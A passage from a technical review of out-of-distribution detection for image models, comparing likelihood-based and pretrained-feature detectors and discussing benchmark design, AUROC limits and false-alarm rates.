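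When a camera sensor starts to add independent noise, neither a full model nor a local one can predict it, so both need about the same number of extra bits to encode the image. Subtracting their scores removes most of this increase, which is the clearest sign of the fault. The ratio might still change a little, because noise also hides the larger structure that gives the full model its advantage.

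Bhuyan measured this trade-off for likelihoods of learned features instead of pixels, by removing each of the three networks in turn from his combined detector. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set.

| Networks | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95.1% | 94.3% | 96.1% |
| Without CLIP | 82.9% | 94.8% | 96.1% |
| Without DINOv2 | 95.8% | 83.0% | 97.2% |
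| Without ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 95.3% | 83.4% |

Each removal lowers the score on one kind of shift by 11 to 13 points and leaves the others unchanged or slightly better. Covering an extra kind of shift therefore lowers scores on the rest by about a point here, much less than the loss from leaving it out if that shift occurs. Without ResNet-50, the detector missed 73% of the corrupted images at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, compared with 21% for the full combination.

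With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, the combination fell to 80.6% on SVHN because the DINOv2 and ResNet-50 models both gave house numbers high likelihoods. The combination uses whichever of its three scores most strongly suggests that an image is out-of-distribution, which can't help much when two of the scores are uninformative and add false alarms.

A single score also makes it hard to know what to do after an alarm. Jaziri and colleagues note that a user might want to clean a noisy image, discard an irrelevant one or retrain on a new kind of object. They compared several detectors based on classifiers and found that they all ranked the types of shift in much the same order. Mirrored and adversarial images scored closest to the familiar ones, and butterflies and handwritten digits scored furthest away. With such a score, a user can set a threshold that ignores mirrored images and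 still flags butterflies, but not one that flags mirrored images and ignores butterflies.

### Whether a high likelihood is a failure at all

Researchers disagree about how a generative model should treat images of house numbers (SVHN). Havtorn and colleagues call a high likelihood for these images "both expected and desirable", based on an argument from data compression. A model trained on complex images learns a varied set of low-level features, which let it encode many other images in few bits. Training on simple images produces fewer such features, so the model compresses complex images poorly. On this view, the high likelihood of SVHN shows that the model has learned general features.

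Ahmed and Courville (2020) argue in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* that what counts as anomalous depends on the task. A detector for a wildlife survey should flag a new species but not a new camera, while a detector that monitors the cameras should do the opposite. A benchmark that treats one whole dataset as in-distribution and another as out-of-distribution doesn't specify which differences the detector should flag, because the datasets differ in many ways at once.

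Li and colleagues go further and argue that the usual methods address the wrong question. Most of their paper concerns classifiers. A network trained only to separate cars from trucks need not learn the features that distinguish a dog from both, so its confidence on a picture of a dog is weak evidence of whether dogs were in its training data. They extend the objection to generative models. They consider typicality more relevant than density, but note that it has several definitions, which can lead to different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

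These positions conflict less than they appear to. Havtorn and colleagues defend the likelihood as a description of images but built a separate score for detection, while Li and colleagues criticise the likelihood as a detector. One can accept both and conclude that a good density model is not a detector by itself.

The main disagreement is over whether a detector can work without any assumption about the unfamiliar images. Havtorn and colleagues want to require that an image be familiar at every level of features. In principle this covers any shift, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each level. Li and colleagues have evidence that this choice matters. When they selected the classifier features that best separated ImageNet from one OOD dataset, detection became worse on others.

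Defining OOD literally, as data from a different source than the training set, is too broad to identify which misses matter. By that definition, a detector trained on CIFAR-10 fails if it accepts house numbers, but it also fails if it accepts an ordinary photograph of a dog from a different website, which hardly anyone would want flagged. Ahmed and Courville's position is the most useful one here, because under it the user must say which differences matter before asking whether the detector finds them.

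### Choosing and testing a detector

The first decision is whether to detect a shift or cope with it. Li and colleagues point out that users often want a classifier to keep working on noisy images or scans from another hospital, not to reject them. Some methods that improve detection make this harder. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be uncertain about a set of outlier images, its accuracy on images with covariate shift fell by more than 10%.

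For detecting new objects, features from a large pretrained network are a better starting point than pixel likelihoods. The DINOv2 nearest-neighbour score, which uses no generative model, beat every detector in the November 2026 comparison on both CIFAR pairs. DINOv2 was trained on a much larger collection of images, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but a user who can download such a network has little reason not to use it. The same score reached only 86.7% on corrupted images, so a user who also cares about image quality needs a second detector. Separate alarms would help to show whether the problem is a new object or poor image quality.

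Examples of likely OOD images can help if they resemble the ones that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for everything else. It handled bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Testing a detector requires more than one OOD dataset. A reasonable set would include images that are simpler than the familiar ones, images that are more complex, new objects in the same style, and familiar objects with the kinds of damage the user expects. Bhuyan recommends choosing damage to suit the application, because a test with blur and noise may not predict how a detector handles weather or a different sensor. Swapping the roles of the familiar and OOD datasets and putting all images through the same resizing and compression also helps, because otherwise a detector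 may succeed by recognising how the files were prepared.

The images used to tune a detector need to exclude the kinds of shift used to test it. When Javid and colleagues used some CelebA images to help choose DUO's settings, its AUROC for CIFAR-100 against other CelebA images rose from 54.4% to 76.9%. Choosing those settings required knowing in advance that the detector would encounter faces.

Published figures are an unreliable substitute for such tests. The detector LMD hides parts of an image and fills them in with a diffusion model. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is 99.2% in Bhuyan's table, which quotes the original paper, but 82.1% in the comparison by Javid and colleagues.

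Even a reliable AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. Bhuyan's combined detector had an AUROC of 95.1% on SVHN, yet it missed 31% of the house numbers at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The problem is worse when shifts are rare. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, a batch of 100,000 contains 100 unfamiliar images. This detector would catch about 69 of them and raise 4,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 73 would be real.
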